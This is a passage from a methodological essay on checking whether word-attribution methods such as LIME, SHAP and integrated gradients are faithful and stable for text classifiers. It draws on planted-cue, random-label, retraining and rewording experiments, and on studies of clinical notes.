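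Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which select some words and predict the label from those words alone. These did much better and selected almost only articles, except for one model that tended to pick the first few words of a review. In the harder version, they sometimes selected useless articles and missed informative ones. By design, the prediction depends only on the selected words, but not necessarily on all of them.

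When only one class of images has a watermark, its absence is a legitimate reason to predict the other class. In their image experiments, the attribution methods often detected a missing watermark less well than a visible one. Word scores cannot show that a phrase is missing. Changing the articles in both classes avoids this problem because every review then contains the evidence for its label.

### When no word should matter

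Planted cues test whether a method finds a real signal. The opposite test removes all signals and checks what the method still highlights. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) built three datasets of 20-token sequences with random labels. One mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another mixed full stops and commas, and the third contained different punctuation marks in random order. They trained BERT and ModernBERT ten times on each dataset, and the classifiers performed at chance level, as expected with random labels.

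If a method had no preferences, its highest-scored token would fall on each of the 20 positions equally often. The study measures the departure from this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Plain gradients and LIME gave these distances for position:

| Texts | BERT, gradient | BERT, LIME | ModernBERT, gradient | ModernBERT, LIME |
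|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the" and full stops | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

On full stops and commas, ModernBERT's gradients strongly favoured the first token. Attribution methods also favoured particular words or punctuation marks. Averaged over six methods, this bias was stronger for ModernBERT than for BERT on all three datasets, but ModernBERT's bias towards particular positions was weaker than BERT's on two of them and equal on the third.

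Kamp, Bakker and Blok conclude that the attribution method must be responsible for these preferences, because the data contain nothing to learn and different methods disagree about the same model. The disagreement is a sound reason, but the lack of anything to learn doesn't rule out the model as a source. A classifier trained on random labels still computes some function of its input, and that function may depend on the first token for no good reason. A gradient method that highlights the first token would then be faithful. The preferences also varied between training runs by more than chance, which suggests that the model contributes to them.

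The usual faithfulness scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, did not single out plain gradients on the punctuation marks. Sufficiency was between −0.07 and 0 for every method, and comprehensiveness was between 0 and 0.01. Kamp, Bakker and Blok suggest using such near-zero scores as a sign that the model has learned nothing. But the scores may be near zero simply because the labels are random. Kamp, Bakker and Blok describe the scores as changes in the probability of the correct label, and with random labels, rises and falls in that probability cancel out on average, even if removing the top token changes every prediction.

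The position preferences were mostly mild when the text contained evidence for its label. In a second experiment, the classifiers learned to recognise statements about cause and effect, with F1 scores above 0.98. Each test text joined three sentences, and the researchers used all six orders, so the most informative sentence came first, second and last equally often. BERT's highest-scored word was slightly more often in the last sentence, especially in texts with no causal statement. ModernBERT had a weaker preference overall. For a hospital, position is therefore most concerning when a classifier is weak or a note contains little evidence for its label.

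### Does success on a planted cue carry over?

Invented tokens that always predict the label are much easier for an attribution method to find than the cues a classifier learns from real clinical notes. A ward's abbreviation may be rare, appear with both labels and overlap with genuine signs of illness. A method could therefore pass every test with an invented token such as "#0" and still miss an abbreviation such as "pt".

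Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, raise this objection to earlier tests and use actors' names in film reviews instead. They trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on 24,862 reviews, of which only 0.3% contained a planted name. Putting the "bad" actor's name into positive reviews lowered accuracy on them from 84% to 54%, and putting the "good" actor's name into negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%. Names that appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and matched the label only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by four points. Researchers can therefore plant rare and imperfect cues that classifiers will learn.

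Eshuijs and colleagues then tested whether attribution methods could distinguish the planted name from a random one. LIME did this better than integrated gradients at the frequencies tested. They also introduced a method that traces the influence of individual attention heads back to tokens. It ranked planted names above random ones about as well as LIME did, with a wider gap between the two groups' scores. However, it had an advantage because they designed it after studying how the model processed these same names.

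The tests also differ from practice because the tester knows which word to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, found that explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know the cue in advance. Attributions could also make a model appear to rely on a cue when it did not. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds by comparing explanations from models trained with and without the cue, so the user doesn't need to know what the cue is. A hospital can use part of this idea by running the same attribution on a classifier trained without the planted phrase.

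If a token decides the label more than 99% of the time and a method ranks it twentieth, there is little reason to trust the method with a weaker cue in the same classifier. The method may still work on other classifiers, since gradient size failed on the LSTM but succeeded on BERT. The test itself may also be at fault. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) notes that a score near zero can mean either that a method is unfaithful or that the test can't detect faithfulness. It proposes checking the test on sentences with exactly one sentiment word, by deleting that word and seeing whether the test detects the change.

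### A hospital's template phrase

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 triage notes, half of them urgent, and wants to know whether an attribution method would reveal a classifier's reliance on template text. It copies 1,000 urgent and 1,000 non-urgent notes and inserts a phrase with no medical content, "Reviewed as per ward protocol", in each copy. It labels all 2,000 copies "urgent" and adds them to the training data. As a decoy, it inserts "Discussed with nursing staff" in 1,000 original notes of each label without changing their labels.

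The test uses 500 new notes that are not urgent and that both the new classifier and one trained on the original notes label correctly. Once the phrase is inserted, it is the only reason for the new classifier to call them urgent. Reasonable pass marks, fixed before anyone sees the results, would be:

| Check | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| The phrase changes the new classifier's label to "urgent" | At least 95% of notes |
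| The decoy changes the new classifier's label | At most 2% |
| The phrase changes the original classifier's label | At most 2% |
| The new classifier's highest-scored word is in the phrase, among notes whose label changed | At least 95% |
| The original classifier's highest-scored word is in the phrase | At most 5% |

The first three rows check the classifiers. If any of these checks fails, the hospital can't draw conclusions about the attribution method. The last two rows check the method, including whether it raises false alarms. In a 200-word note, random scores would rank one of the phrase's five words first 2.5% of the time. A result of 95% on 500 notes has a margin of error of about two percentage points, not counting differences between training runs.

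Leave-one-out may fail here if either "Reviewed as per" or "ward protocol" is enough for the classifier, just as it assigned no importance to "seizure" and "convulsion" in the toy note. The known answer is the whole phrase, so the hospital should also delete all five words together and check whether the classifier's score falls more than when other five-word passages are deleted. If deleting the phrase causes the largest fall, leave-one-out works for phrases in this classifier but not for single words.

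The hospital should then weaken the cue, for example by labelling only 90% or 80% of the copies "urgent", because real template text can have a small effect. In a classifier of chest X-ray reports, *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) found that adding "chest examination" to every report raised recall for "no finding" by 2.1% and lowered recall for "finding" by 2.2%. A weaker phrase shouldn't always rank first, so to pass this test, its average score should instead fall as its measured effect on the confidence falls. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024), the SHAP values of planted words for BERT also shrank as the researchers weakened the link between those words and the label.

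## Testing whether attributions stay the same

A planted-cue test shows whether a method can find a word that matters, but a hospital also needs to know whether it would get the same list of words tomorrow. To find out, it can compute two attributions for the same note and compare them. What the comparison reveals depends on what changed in between:

| What changes | Procedure | What a different attribution can mean |
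|---|---|---|
| The random samples | Run LIME or SHAP again on the same classifier and note | Sampling error |
| The training run | Retrain the classifier on the same data from a new random start | The classifiers use different words, or the method is unreliable |
| The wording | Replace some words with synonyms | The meaning changed, the classifier reacts to the wording, or the method is unreliable |
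| The method | Score the same note with, say, LIME and integrated gradients | The methods measure different things, or at least one is wrong |

A change in the scores is clear evidence of a problem with the method only when the method is rerun with new samples, because the classifier and the note stay the same. If the classifier is retrained or the note is reworded, even a perfectly faithful attribution may have to change. Unchanged scores are weak evidence that a method is reliable in any of these tests, because it can repeat the same mistake every time.

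### Measuring how far two attributions agree

Readers mostly look at the highest-scored words, so many studies compare two lists of the top k words. The Jaccard overlap is the number of words on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Suppose the top five words for the triage line are "chest", "pain", "worried", "Sudden" and "fever" in one run, and "chest", "pain", "worried", "wife" and "no" in another. The lists share three words and contain seven distinct words in total, so the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43.

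Whether 0.43 is good depends on the length of the text. The triage line has only seven words, so any two lists of five must share at least three words, and 0.43 is the lowest possible result. In a 200-word note, two random lists of five share a word about one time in eight, so 0.43 would be far above chance. Some studies compare the top quarter of all tokens, for which random lists overlap by about 0.14.

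Rank correlation uses every word instead of only the top few. For n words without ties, Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

where d_i is the difference between word i's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. In a long note, this mostly measures the order of words that hardly matter. If two runs agree exactly on the top ten words of a 1,000-word note but put the other 990 in random order, the correlation is only about 0.03, although a doctor reading the top ten would see no difference.

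Rank-biased overlap takes the share of words that two ranked lists have in common at each depth (the top word, the top two, the top three and so on) and averages these shares, with weights that shrink by a constant factor at each step. With a factor of 0.8, swapping the top two words lowers the result from 1 to 0.80, while swapping the fourth and fifth lowers it only to 0.97. The Jaccard overlap of the top five words would be 1 in both cases because it ignores order.

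### New samples for the same model and text

Leave-one-out and ordinary gradients involve no random sampling, so this problem mainly affects LIME and SHAP. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, ran each method 50 times on the same input and averaged the Jaccard overlap between pairs of runs. They tested six kinds of classifier on four tabular datasets rather than on text. With 10 features, SHAP selected the same ones every time. With 15, 30 or 279 features it did not, and they concluded that SHAP is generally no more stable than LIME.

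The software's default settings explain the difference. For n features, SHAP evaluates at most 2n + 2,048 combinations, which is enough to cover every combination when there are 11 or fewer features. The seven-word triage line would therefore get the same SHAP scores on every run, while a note of twelve or more words would get estimates that can vary between runs.

If the true scores of "fever" and "wife" in a note with 400 distinct words are 0.03 and 0.01, the earlier error estimates imply that LIME would rank "wife" above "fever" in about one run in four with 1,000 perturbed copies, and in about one run in 45 with 5,000.

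In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) varied the number of altered copies of each text that LIME used from 1,000 to 7,000, and compared each explanation with one from the default 5,000. They used BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The average similarity on three datasets ranged from 71.5% to 84.0% and was lowest for film reviews. For those reviews, small changes in the number of copies made a large difference below 4,000. Each run also drew new copies, so these figures reflect ordinary sampling error as well as the change in the number of copies.

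Sampling error is the easiest instability to fix, because averaging ten runs helps about as much as using ten times as many copies. But either method only brings the scores closer to the values LIME converges to, which still depend on the bandwidth.

### Models trained from different random starts

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. They used BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both on financial headlines, sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews and biographies labelled by profession. The two classifiers in a pair agreed on the label for 88–98% of the test texts.

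The researchers then compared the top quarter of tokens in texts that both classifiers labelled the same way. The average overlap ranged from 0.56 for integrated gradients to 0.68 for gradient size. In one example, both classifiers gave a positive label to a film review sentence containing the phrase "a deftly wrought suspense yarn". The tokens with the largest gradients were "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie" for one classifier, and "heart", "suspense", "at", "yarn" and two fragments of "deftly" for the other. Only two of the ten distinct tokens appear in both lists, an overlap of 0.20.

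Zafar and colleagues consider this a failure because they expect models that behave identically to have identical attributions. But they compared only the labels, so the two classifiers may have relied on different words. The researchers suggest redundancy as one possible cause, since a review that praises a film in several ways gives a classifier several words to rely on.

A hospital can test whether such a difference is real by deleting each classifier's top words from both classifiers' inputs. Suppose deleting the first classifier's top words lowers its confidence by 0.40 and the second classifier's by 0.15, while deleting the second classifier's top words lowers the first's confidence by 0.15 and the second's by 0.40. The classifiers then depend on different words. If deleting either list lowers both classifiers' confidence equally, the attributions have exaggerated the difference.

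The starting weights differed only in the layers the researchers added on top of each pretrained network. The researchers also trained at most the last two layers of that network, so classifiers with more retrained layers might disagree more.

#### Replacing trained weights with random ones

An attribution should change if the classifier loses what it has learned. To test this, Zafar and colleagues gave the added layers random weights and compared the resulting attributions with those of the trained classifier. These are the average overlaps over 16 combinations of model and dataset:

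| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and randomised | Combinations where the two overlaps differ by at most 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 | 14 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.67 | 0.64 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 | 7 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0 |

Only SHAP clearly distinguished a trained classifier from a randomised one. This counts against the gradient methods, but the classifiers were only partly randomised, because the network below the added layers kept its weights. On whole film reviews, the randomised BERT classifier was right 27% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it apparently still distinguished praise from criticism but usually returned the opposite label. Such a classifier may depend on the same words as the original, with the sign of each word's effect reversed. Part of SHAP's advantage may be that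 its scores have signs and can show this reversal, whereas the gradient methods returned only sizes here.

Zafar and colleagues also object that the methods beat random scores on deletion tests of the randomised classifiers. On film-review sentences, the randomised BERT classifier's label changed after 26% of tokens were deleted in order of SHAP score, compared with 49% in random order. I would expect this from a faithful method, since a classifier with random weights still responds to some words more than others.

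 A good deletion score therefore can't show that the classifier has learned anything sensible.

### Scoring sentences instead of words

In a follow-up study, *More Than Words*, Zafar and colleagues tested whether scoring whole sentences makes attributions more stable. They ran SHAP ten times on each text and measured how much the top quarter of the units (tokens or sentences) overlapped between runs. Deleting whole sentences instead of tokens raised the typical overlap by 62 to 67 percentage points on film reviews. On abstracts of medical papers, it rose by 63 to 65 points for three of the four models and by 25 for RoBERTa.

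Most of this gain probably comes from having fewer combinations to test. The medical abstracts averaged eight sentences, which can be kept or deleted in only 256 combinations, and SHAP could use more than 2,000 model runs. Wikipedia articles averaged 117 sentences, far too many to test every combination, and the gain there was only 12 to 36 points. Adding up token scores within each sentence often made the results less stable than the token scores themselves, so the improvement depends on deleting whole sentences.

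When SHAP explained two classifiers trained from different random starts, using sentences also raised the overlap between their attributions by 9 to 17 points on the medical abstracts, but lowered it by 4 to 25 points on the Wikipedia articles. The medical classifiers were only 60% to 65% accurate, and those from the two training runs gave the same label to 80% to 91% of abstracts, so some disagreement between their attributions is unsurprising.

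Scoring whole sentences is more stable but less precise. Deleting tokens in the order of their SHAP scores changed the BERT classifier's label on a medical abstract after 25% of the tokens were removed, while deleting whole sentences took 55% of the text. A single score for a sentence such as "No chest pain, but sudden weakness on the left" would also hide that its two halves support opposite labels.

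It is less clear whether highlighting sentences helps readers. People labelled 84% of film reviews correctly with sentences highlighted, 80% with tokens highlighted and 87% with no highlights. The difference between sentences and tokens did not reach the researchers' threshold for significance. They left the medical abstracts out of this experiment because labelling them would have required experts.

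### Rewording the text

Burger and colleagues also searched for small rewordings that change a LIME explanation as much as possible. They counted a reworded text as equivalent to the original only if it met these conditions:

- The classifier gives it the same label.
- A measure of semantic similarity between the two texts stays above a threshold.
- The number of replaced words stays below a set share of the distinct words.
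- The top-scored words of the original explanation also appear in the new one.
- Each new word has the same part of speech as the old one and a similar word embedding.

Their program, XAIFooler, skips stopwords and the top-scored words. It goes through the remaining words in order of how much deleting each one affects the prediction, tries the permitted substitutes, and keeps a change if it lowers the rank-biased overlap with the original explanation. In one example, a patient describes joint pain and a skin rash that worsens in winter, and the classifier predicts peptic ulcers. Replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moved "joint" from third to eleventh in the explanation's ranking without changing the predicted label.

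No doctor would think that those two changes altered the case, but the classifier's confidence may have changed. The conditions require only the same label, so confidence could fall from 0.94 to 0.55, and a faithful attribution would then have to change too. Deleting "joint pain" from both versions would help show whether the classifier or LIME caused the difference in attributions. If confidence falls equally in both, the classifier treats the phrase the same way, and LIME probably caused the difference.

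Sampling error can also exaggerate the effect of rewording. A program that tries many substitutes and keeps the one with the lowest overlap will tend to select LIME runs whose overlap is low by chance. Burger and colleagues criticise an earlier rewording study for using only 500 copies per explanation, which overstates LIME's instability. A hospital should rerun LIME on the original and the reworded note, and compare the overlap between the two versions with the overlap between reruns of the original. If the overlap is 0.65 between versions and 0.70 between reruns, the rewording has had very little effect.

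A search that finds no damaging rewording doesn't prove that an explanation is stable, because a better search might find one. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) therefore looks at other ways to search.

General similarity measures are risky for clinical text. "Acute" and "severe" can be near-synonyms in everyday speech, but doctors use "acute" for an illness that began suddenly and "severe" for one that is bad. *DARE* (Ivankay and colleagues, 2023) adapted rewording tests to biomedical texts by using replacements that suit the field, and found that attributions were fragile there too. Training classifiers on adversarially reworded texts, or with a penalty for changes in the attributions, made the attributions more stable. But both methods produce a different classifier, and rewarding stability directly doesn't ensure that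 the scores are faithful.

Developers can also deliberately build models that yield misleading attributions, so a stable result from an untrusted model is weak evidence.

### Another method for the same model and text

Amparore and colleagues used LIME and SHAP to find the four most important of ten features in a prediction about caffeine use, and the two methods selected different sets. The researchers expected this because the methods define importance differently. LIME measures how the output responds to changes near the input, while SHAP compares each feature with a background value. Leave-one-out and SHAP likewise give different attributions for "seizure" in the toy note, though neither is wrong. Such differences are evidence of an error only if the methods are supposed to estimate the same quantity.

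The best-known dispute of this kind concerns attention. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores in recurrent classifiers, some trained on hospital notes. The attention weights often correlated only weakly with the other scores. Jain and Wallace also found very different attention weights that led to nearly the same predictions, and argued that the original weights therefore can't be the unique reason for a prediction.

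Redundancy alone could produce such a result. If a network's internal vectors for "seizure" and "convulsion" carry the same information, moving all the attention from one word to the other leaves the output unchanged. The original attention weights would still describe what the network did, but they wouldn't show that the output depended on "seizure" in particular.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what "explanation" means, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model because its parts learn together. They trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention weights, and used several random seeds to see how much the weights vary without such training. The alternative weights worked poorly as a guide for a simpler model, which suggests that the original weights had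 captured something useful about the words.

This reply shows that attention weights aren't arbitrary, but useful weights can still fail to predict the effect of deleting a word. The weak correlations are also inconclusive, since attention, gradients and leave-one-out measure different things.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) found that practitioners often resolve conflicts between methods with ad hoc rules of thumb. Testing the classifier directly is usually better. If LIME ranks "worried" first in a note and integrated gradients ranks "fever" first, deleting each word in turn shows which one the classifier's confidence depends on more, at least while the rest of the note is present. Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it appears. LIME and kernel SHAP both run the classifier on texts with many missing words, so they can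 agree because this distorts both results in the same way.

### What a stability guarantee promises

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use "stability" to describe the predicted label rather than the scores. They keep only the highest-scored words, mask the rest, and then restore up to r of the masked words at random. The stability rate is the probability that the label stays the same as it was with the highest-scored words alone.

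Suppose the selected words in the triage line are "chest" and "pain". There are 16 ways to restore up to two of the other five words, counting the case where none are restored. If the label stays "urgent" in 15 of them, the stability rate is 15/16, or about 0.94.

A long note has too many combinations to check them all, so Jin and colleagues estimate the rate from a random sample. To get within ε of the true rate with a probability of at least 1 − δ, they need a sample of size

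N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε and δ both at 0.1, as in their experiments, this comes to 150 runs of the classifier, or 1.5 seconds at 10 milliseconds each. The number of runs does not depend on the length of the note. Reducing the error to 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 runs, or three minutes per note.

An older guarantee covers every possible way of restoring words, but it applies only to a smoothed classifier, which averages its predictions over copies of the text that keep each word with probability λ. The guarantee covers at most 1/(2λ) restored words. Covering two requires λ to be 0.25 or lower, which removes at least three-quarters of the words on average and lowers accuracy. The sampling method works on the original classifier. Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing, with λ at 0.5 or above, generally raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy, but the smoothed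 classifier is still a different model from the one in use.

A high stability rate can be misleading, because a classifier that labels every text "urgent" has a rate of 1 for any selection of words. The rate also measures agreement with the label for the selected words alone, which may differ from the label for the full note, so a hospital should check that the two labels match. In tests with RoBERTa on tweets, the rates differed little between attribution methods, although on images LIME and SHAP did better than gradient methods.

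Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how many words they select and how they mask the rest. They selected the top quarter, so when r is small, most of the text stays masked and may be unfamiliar to the classifier. The guarantee also applies to only one list of words, so if a second LIME run produces a different list, the hospital has to estimate the rate again.

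## Tests on clinical notes and other medical text

Most of the faithfulness and stability tests so far used film reviews, headlines and similar text. Clinical notes have several features that make word scores go wrong in particular ways:

| Feature | Example | Error it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A discharge summary of over 1,000 tokens | Words past the classifier's limit get no score, and scores from random samples are noisy |
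| Copied and template text | "Reviewed as per ward protocol" | The classifier learns the phrase, so a faithful attribution looks absurd |
| Abbreviations | "SBP" | A list of top words across many notes mixes different meanings |
| Numbers | "68/40" | The credit goes to "40", which means nothing alone |
| Negation | "no fever" | Deleting "no" gives the patient a fever |
| Multi-word terms | "chronic kidney disease" | Scores for "chronic" and "disease" don't show the effect of the whole term |
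| Repeated findings | "seizure" and "convulsion" | Leave-one-out gives both words zero |

A classifier's length limit is easy to overlook because a heatmap doesn't show where the text was cut off. Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) cut discharge summaries off at 1,024 tokens in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, and van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2022) cut admission notes off at 512 in *This Patient Looks Like That Patient*.

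Abbreviations and spelling mostly cause problems when scores from many notes are combined. Van Aken and colleagues point out that "SBP" can mean systolic blood pressure or spontaneous bacterial peritonitis, an infection in the abdomen, so its average score would describe neither. "Mets" and "metastases" mean the same thing, so the importance of that concept would be split between two scores. For *Accurate and Reliable Classification of Unstructured Reports on Their Diagnostic Goal*, Rietberg, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) corrected misspellings and merged synonyms by hand before comparing highlighted words with a radiologist's lists.

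Standard wording can also make a classifier look better than it is. In *Exploring the performance and explainability of fine-tuned BERT models*, Talebi, Tong and colleagues (2024) removed duplicate orders for brain scans before dividing them into training and test sets, but similar orders remained. A classifier can label those correctly by recognising the wording, and a faithful attribution would then highlight that wording rather than words about the illness.

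### Function words at the top of the list

Miok and colleagues studied LIME on 467 discharge summaries of kidney stone patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified hospital records. They trained ModernBERT to predict whether a patient's stay was longer than the group's median.

The researchers collected the ten highest-scored tokens from each of 20 summaries. The most frequent included underscores, numbers, "no", "and" and "Your". After they filtered out stopwords, symbols and trivial words, the list included "pain", "blood", "ureteral" and "cystoscopy", an examination of the bladder with a camera.

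Miok and colleagues consider the high ranking of function words a weakness of token scores and suggest that the words' frequency or position causes it. Frequency is a likely cause because, by default, LIME deletes every occurrence of a word at once. In one altered note in their paper, all four occurrences of "and" are missing while both occurrences of "with" remain. Deleting "and" from a long summary may therefore remove dozens of words, compared with one or two for "cystoscopy".

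But the classifier may really use these tokens. Doctors write a discharge summary at the end of a stay, and a longer stay usually gives them more to report. The number of times "and" appears could therefore help predict the length of stay, as could the number of underscores, which replace names and dates in MIMIC-IV. If the classifier does use these tokens, a faithful attribution would highlight them, and filtering them from the list would hide that use, including any reliance on "no".

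Odd highlights can be evidence of how a classifier works, as they are for van Aken and colleagues' model, ProtoPatient. The model predicts which of 1,266 diagnoses a patient will have at discharge. For each diagnosis, it gives every token an attention weight, computes the weighted sum of the token vectors, and measures the distance between this sum and a learned vector that represents a typical patient with the diagnosis. The highlighted tokens are those with the largest weights, so they directly affect the prediction.

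Two doctors checked the highlights for 203 diagnoses in 20 patient letters and found them mostly relevant for 150 of the diagnoses. Many of the poor highlights contained stopwords or punctuation, mainly for common conditions such as hypertension and anaemia. Van Aken and colleagues explain that notes and labels often omit these conditions, so the model can't learn which words indicate them. But the highlights are attention weights, and the vector for any token, even a comma, may also contain information from the words around it.

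Rietberg and colleagues kept function words out of the attributions by removing stopwords, numbers and punctuation before classification. The standard Dutch stopword list they used includes the words for "no" and "not", so the classifier couldn't distinguish "new lesions" from "no new lesions". This may matter little for their task of identifying why a doctor had ordered a scan, but it would be dangerous in triage.

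### How many words a prediction needs

Miok and colleagues also deleted LIME's top ten tokens one at a time from 20 test notes. The first one or two deletions usually lowered the classifier's confidence sharply, but after three or four, further deletions barely changed it. Deleting random tokens lowered it more gradually. The researchers conclude that most of the highlighted words contribute little and that long lists of them encourage overinterpretation.

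The comparison with random tokens is good evidence that LIME found some words that mattered, but the flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. If the classifier responds to two words only in combination, like "stiff" and "neck" in the toy note, deleting the second changes nothing once the first is gone. The curve also flattens once the confidence has fallen as far as it can. Deleting only the fourth to tenth words from the intact note would show whether they matter.

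#### When five words are enough but not necessary

Rietberg and colleagues tested both keeping and removing the top words. They used 823 Dutch reports on MRI scans of patients with multiple sclerosis, which a radiologist had labelled by the purpose of the scan: 271 for diagnosis, 531 for progression and 21 for monitoring of complications. Each attribution method chose five words per report. These are the accuracies for BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT:

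| Text given to the classifier | SHAP | LIME | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Only the five words | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Everything except the five words | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

SHAP's five words were almost enough by themselves to classify the reports, yet removing them lowered accuracy by only three percentage points. We would expect this if the reports contain several clues to the purpose of the scan. Rietberg and colleagues say that LIME's five words were also enough, but accuracy with those words was only 0.76, compared with 0.65 for always choosing the most common label.

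They conclude that integrated gradients failed to find the important words, because accuracy was lowest when the model was given only the five words that method chose. The removal test suggests the opposite, since removing the words chosen by integrated gradients lowered accuracy by 17 points, more than removing those chosen by either of the other methods. Integrated gradients also produced the largest drop for the two other Dutch language models they tested.

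For BERTje, integrated gradients put 32% of its weight on words that the radiologist considered irrelevant, compared with 5% for SHAP and 6% for LIME. If the classifier makes mistakes without those words, it may be relying on them, and someone judging the methods by plausibility would then reject the one that exposed the problem. Removing five random words for comparison would have helped to settle this, but Rietberg and colleagues didn't do so.

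In the same study, a logistic regression on weighted word counts reached an accuracy of 0.89, almost the same as BERTje's. Because this model is linear, a hospital could use it instead of BERTje for a task like this one and avoid most of the uncertainty about attributions.

#### Short orders for brain scans

Talebi and colleagues trained BERT to choose among ten MRI protocols. Their data were about 88,000 orders, each containing the reason for the scan and the patient's age and gender. They used integrated gradients to rank the words and deleted up to four from either end of the ranking. Deleting the most important words lowered the F1 score from 0.89 to 0.62, while deleting the least important ones lowered it only to 0.86. It isn't clear from their description how many deletions it took to reach 0.62.

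The result shows that the top-ranked words matter more than the bottom-ranked ones, which they call strong evidence that the scores are valid. But the test is easy to pass if the bottom-ranked words are mostly "for" and "of". Comparing the top-ranked words with random words would be a harder test.

The scores were useful for studying mistakes. Talebi and colleagues attribute 15% of the classifier's errors to its failure to consider the patient's age. In one case, it chose the protocol for seizures although an earlier scan had shown possible swelling in the brain, and the patient's age had a low score. In people over 50, a tumour is often the cause of seizures. A low score doesn't prove that the classifier ignored the age, since age may matter only in combination with other words. Changing the age in the order and running the classifier again would test this directly.

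#### Code words with a known effect

Delaunay tested redundancy in short triage notes where the right answer was known. The notes described routine cases but contained code words such as "velvet" and "cobalt". The question given to the classifier included a rule that a note with certain code words needed immediate care. This table gives the share of the highest-scored words that were code words, taking as many top words as the note had code words:

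| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two code words is enough | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Any of three code words is enough | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Both code words are necessary | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Each row covers 26 to 28 cases from four models and leaves out cases where the classifier didn't follow the rule. As with the toy notes, leave-one-out has trouble only when one word can replace another. KernelSHAP found every code word, but these notes were short, and the 512 combinations that Delaunay used cover much less of a long discharge summary.

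KernelSHAP's scores can't distinguish the first rule from the third, so Delaunay also measured how pairs of top words interact. With probabilities, this recovered the rule in 82% of cases where either of two words was enough and 57% of cases where any of three was enough. With log-odds, the rates rose to 100% and 89%. The lower rates with probabilities make sense because a single code word already pushes the probability close to 1, which hides the effect of the others.

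### Confident predictions on broken notes

Miok and colleagues wrote a short discharge summary about a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease who arrived with chest pain and breathlessness. LIME then made 500 versions of it with random words removed. In 86 of them (17.2%), the classifier put the probability of a long stay above 0.75. One of these, with a probability of 0.778, was missing "chest", "kidney" and "hypertension", and some had only ten tokens left.

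The researchers see this as a fundamental flaw in methods that explain a classifier by altering its input. The experiment is weaker than it appears, because they trained the classifier only on patients with kidney stones, so a note about a possible heart attack was out-of-distribution before LIME deleted anything.

They also don't report the probability for the intact note. If it was 0.95, most of the deletions lowered it considerably, as we would expect. If it was 0.60, many deletions raised it, which would be much more worrying.

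The number 86 is unsurprising in itself because LIME is equally likely to delete any number of distinct words, which means about 17% of its versions keep at least 83% of them. Even the version with a probability of 0.778 mentions a 65-year-old with diabetes, chronic disease, pain and nitroglycerin, so a doctor who had to choose might also predict a long stay. The ten-token versions are a better reason for concern, but Miok and colleagues don't say how many there were.

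When LIME deletes words from a note, the classifier's high confidence on the remaining fragment makes the attribution less reliable only if that confidence has little to do with the words left. If the word "diabetes" keeps the probability high, LIME's scores should reflect that. But the scores partly reflect how the classifier reacts to short texts if any ten words would produce a similar probability. Running the classifier on an empty note and on random words from other patients' notes would help distinguish these cases.

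Miok and colleagues list instability as another problem, but contrary to their claim, this experiment doesn't demonstrate it even indirectly. Its 500 outputs are for different versions of a note, so they can't show how much the scores would change if LIME ran again. Delaunay comes closer to measuring this, using ten short texts, half of them triage notes. On a question with three possible answers, LIME's rankings from 512 and 1,024 combinations had an average rank correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.84 for KernelSHAP.

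#### Deletion and placeholders

Delaunay also compared deleting words with replacing them by the word "MASK" in square brackets. The audited classifiers have no mask token, so the placeholder is simply unfamiliar text. These are the comprehensiveness scores (higher is better) for the smallest classifier, on triage notes with three possible labels:

| Method | Deletion | Placeholder |
|---|---|---|
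| LIME | 0.464 | 0.406 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.453 | 0.426 |
| KernelSHAP on log-odds | 0.446 | 0.400 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.433 | 0.385 |
| Random ranking | 0.056 | 0.111 |

Replacing words with a placeholder instead of deleting them lowered the score of every attribution method but doubled the random ranking's score. This suggests that the placeholder disturbed the classifier even when it replaced unimportant words, so deletion is the better choice for these models. The placeholder also moved KernelSHAP ahead of LIME, but their scores are so close that the order means little.

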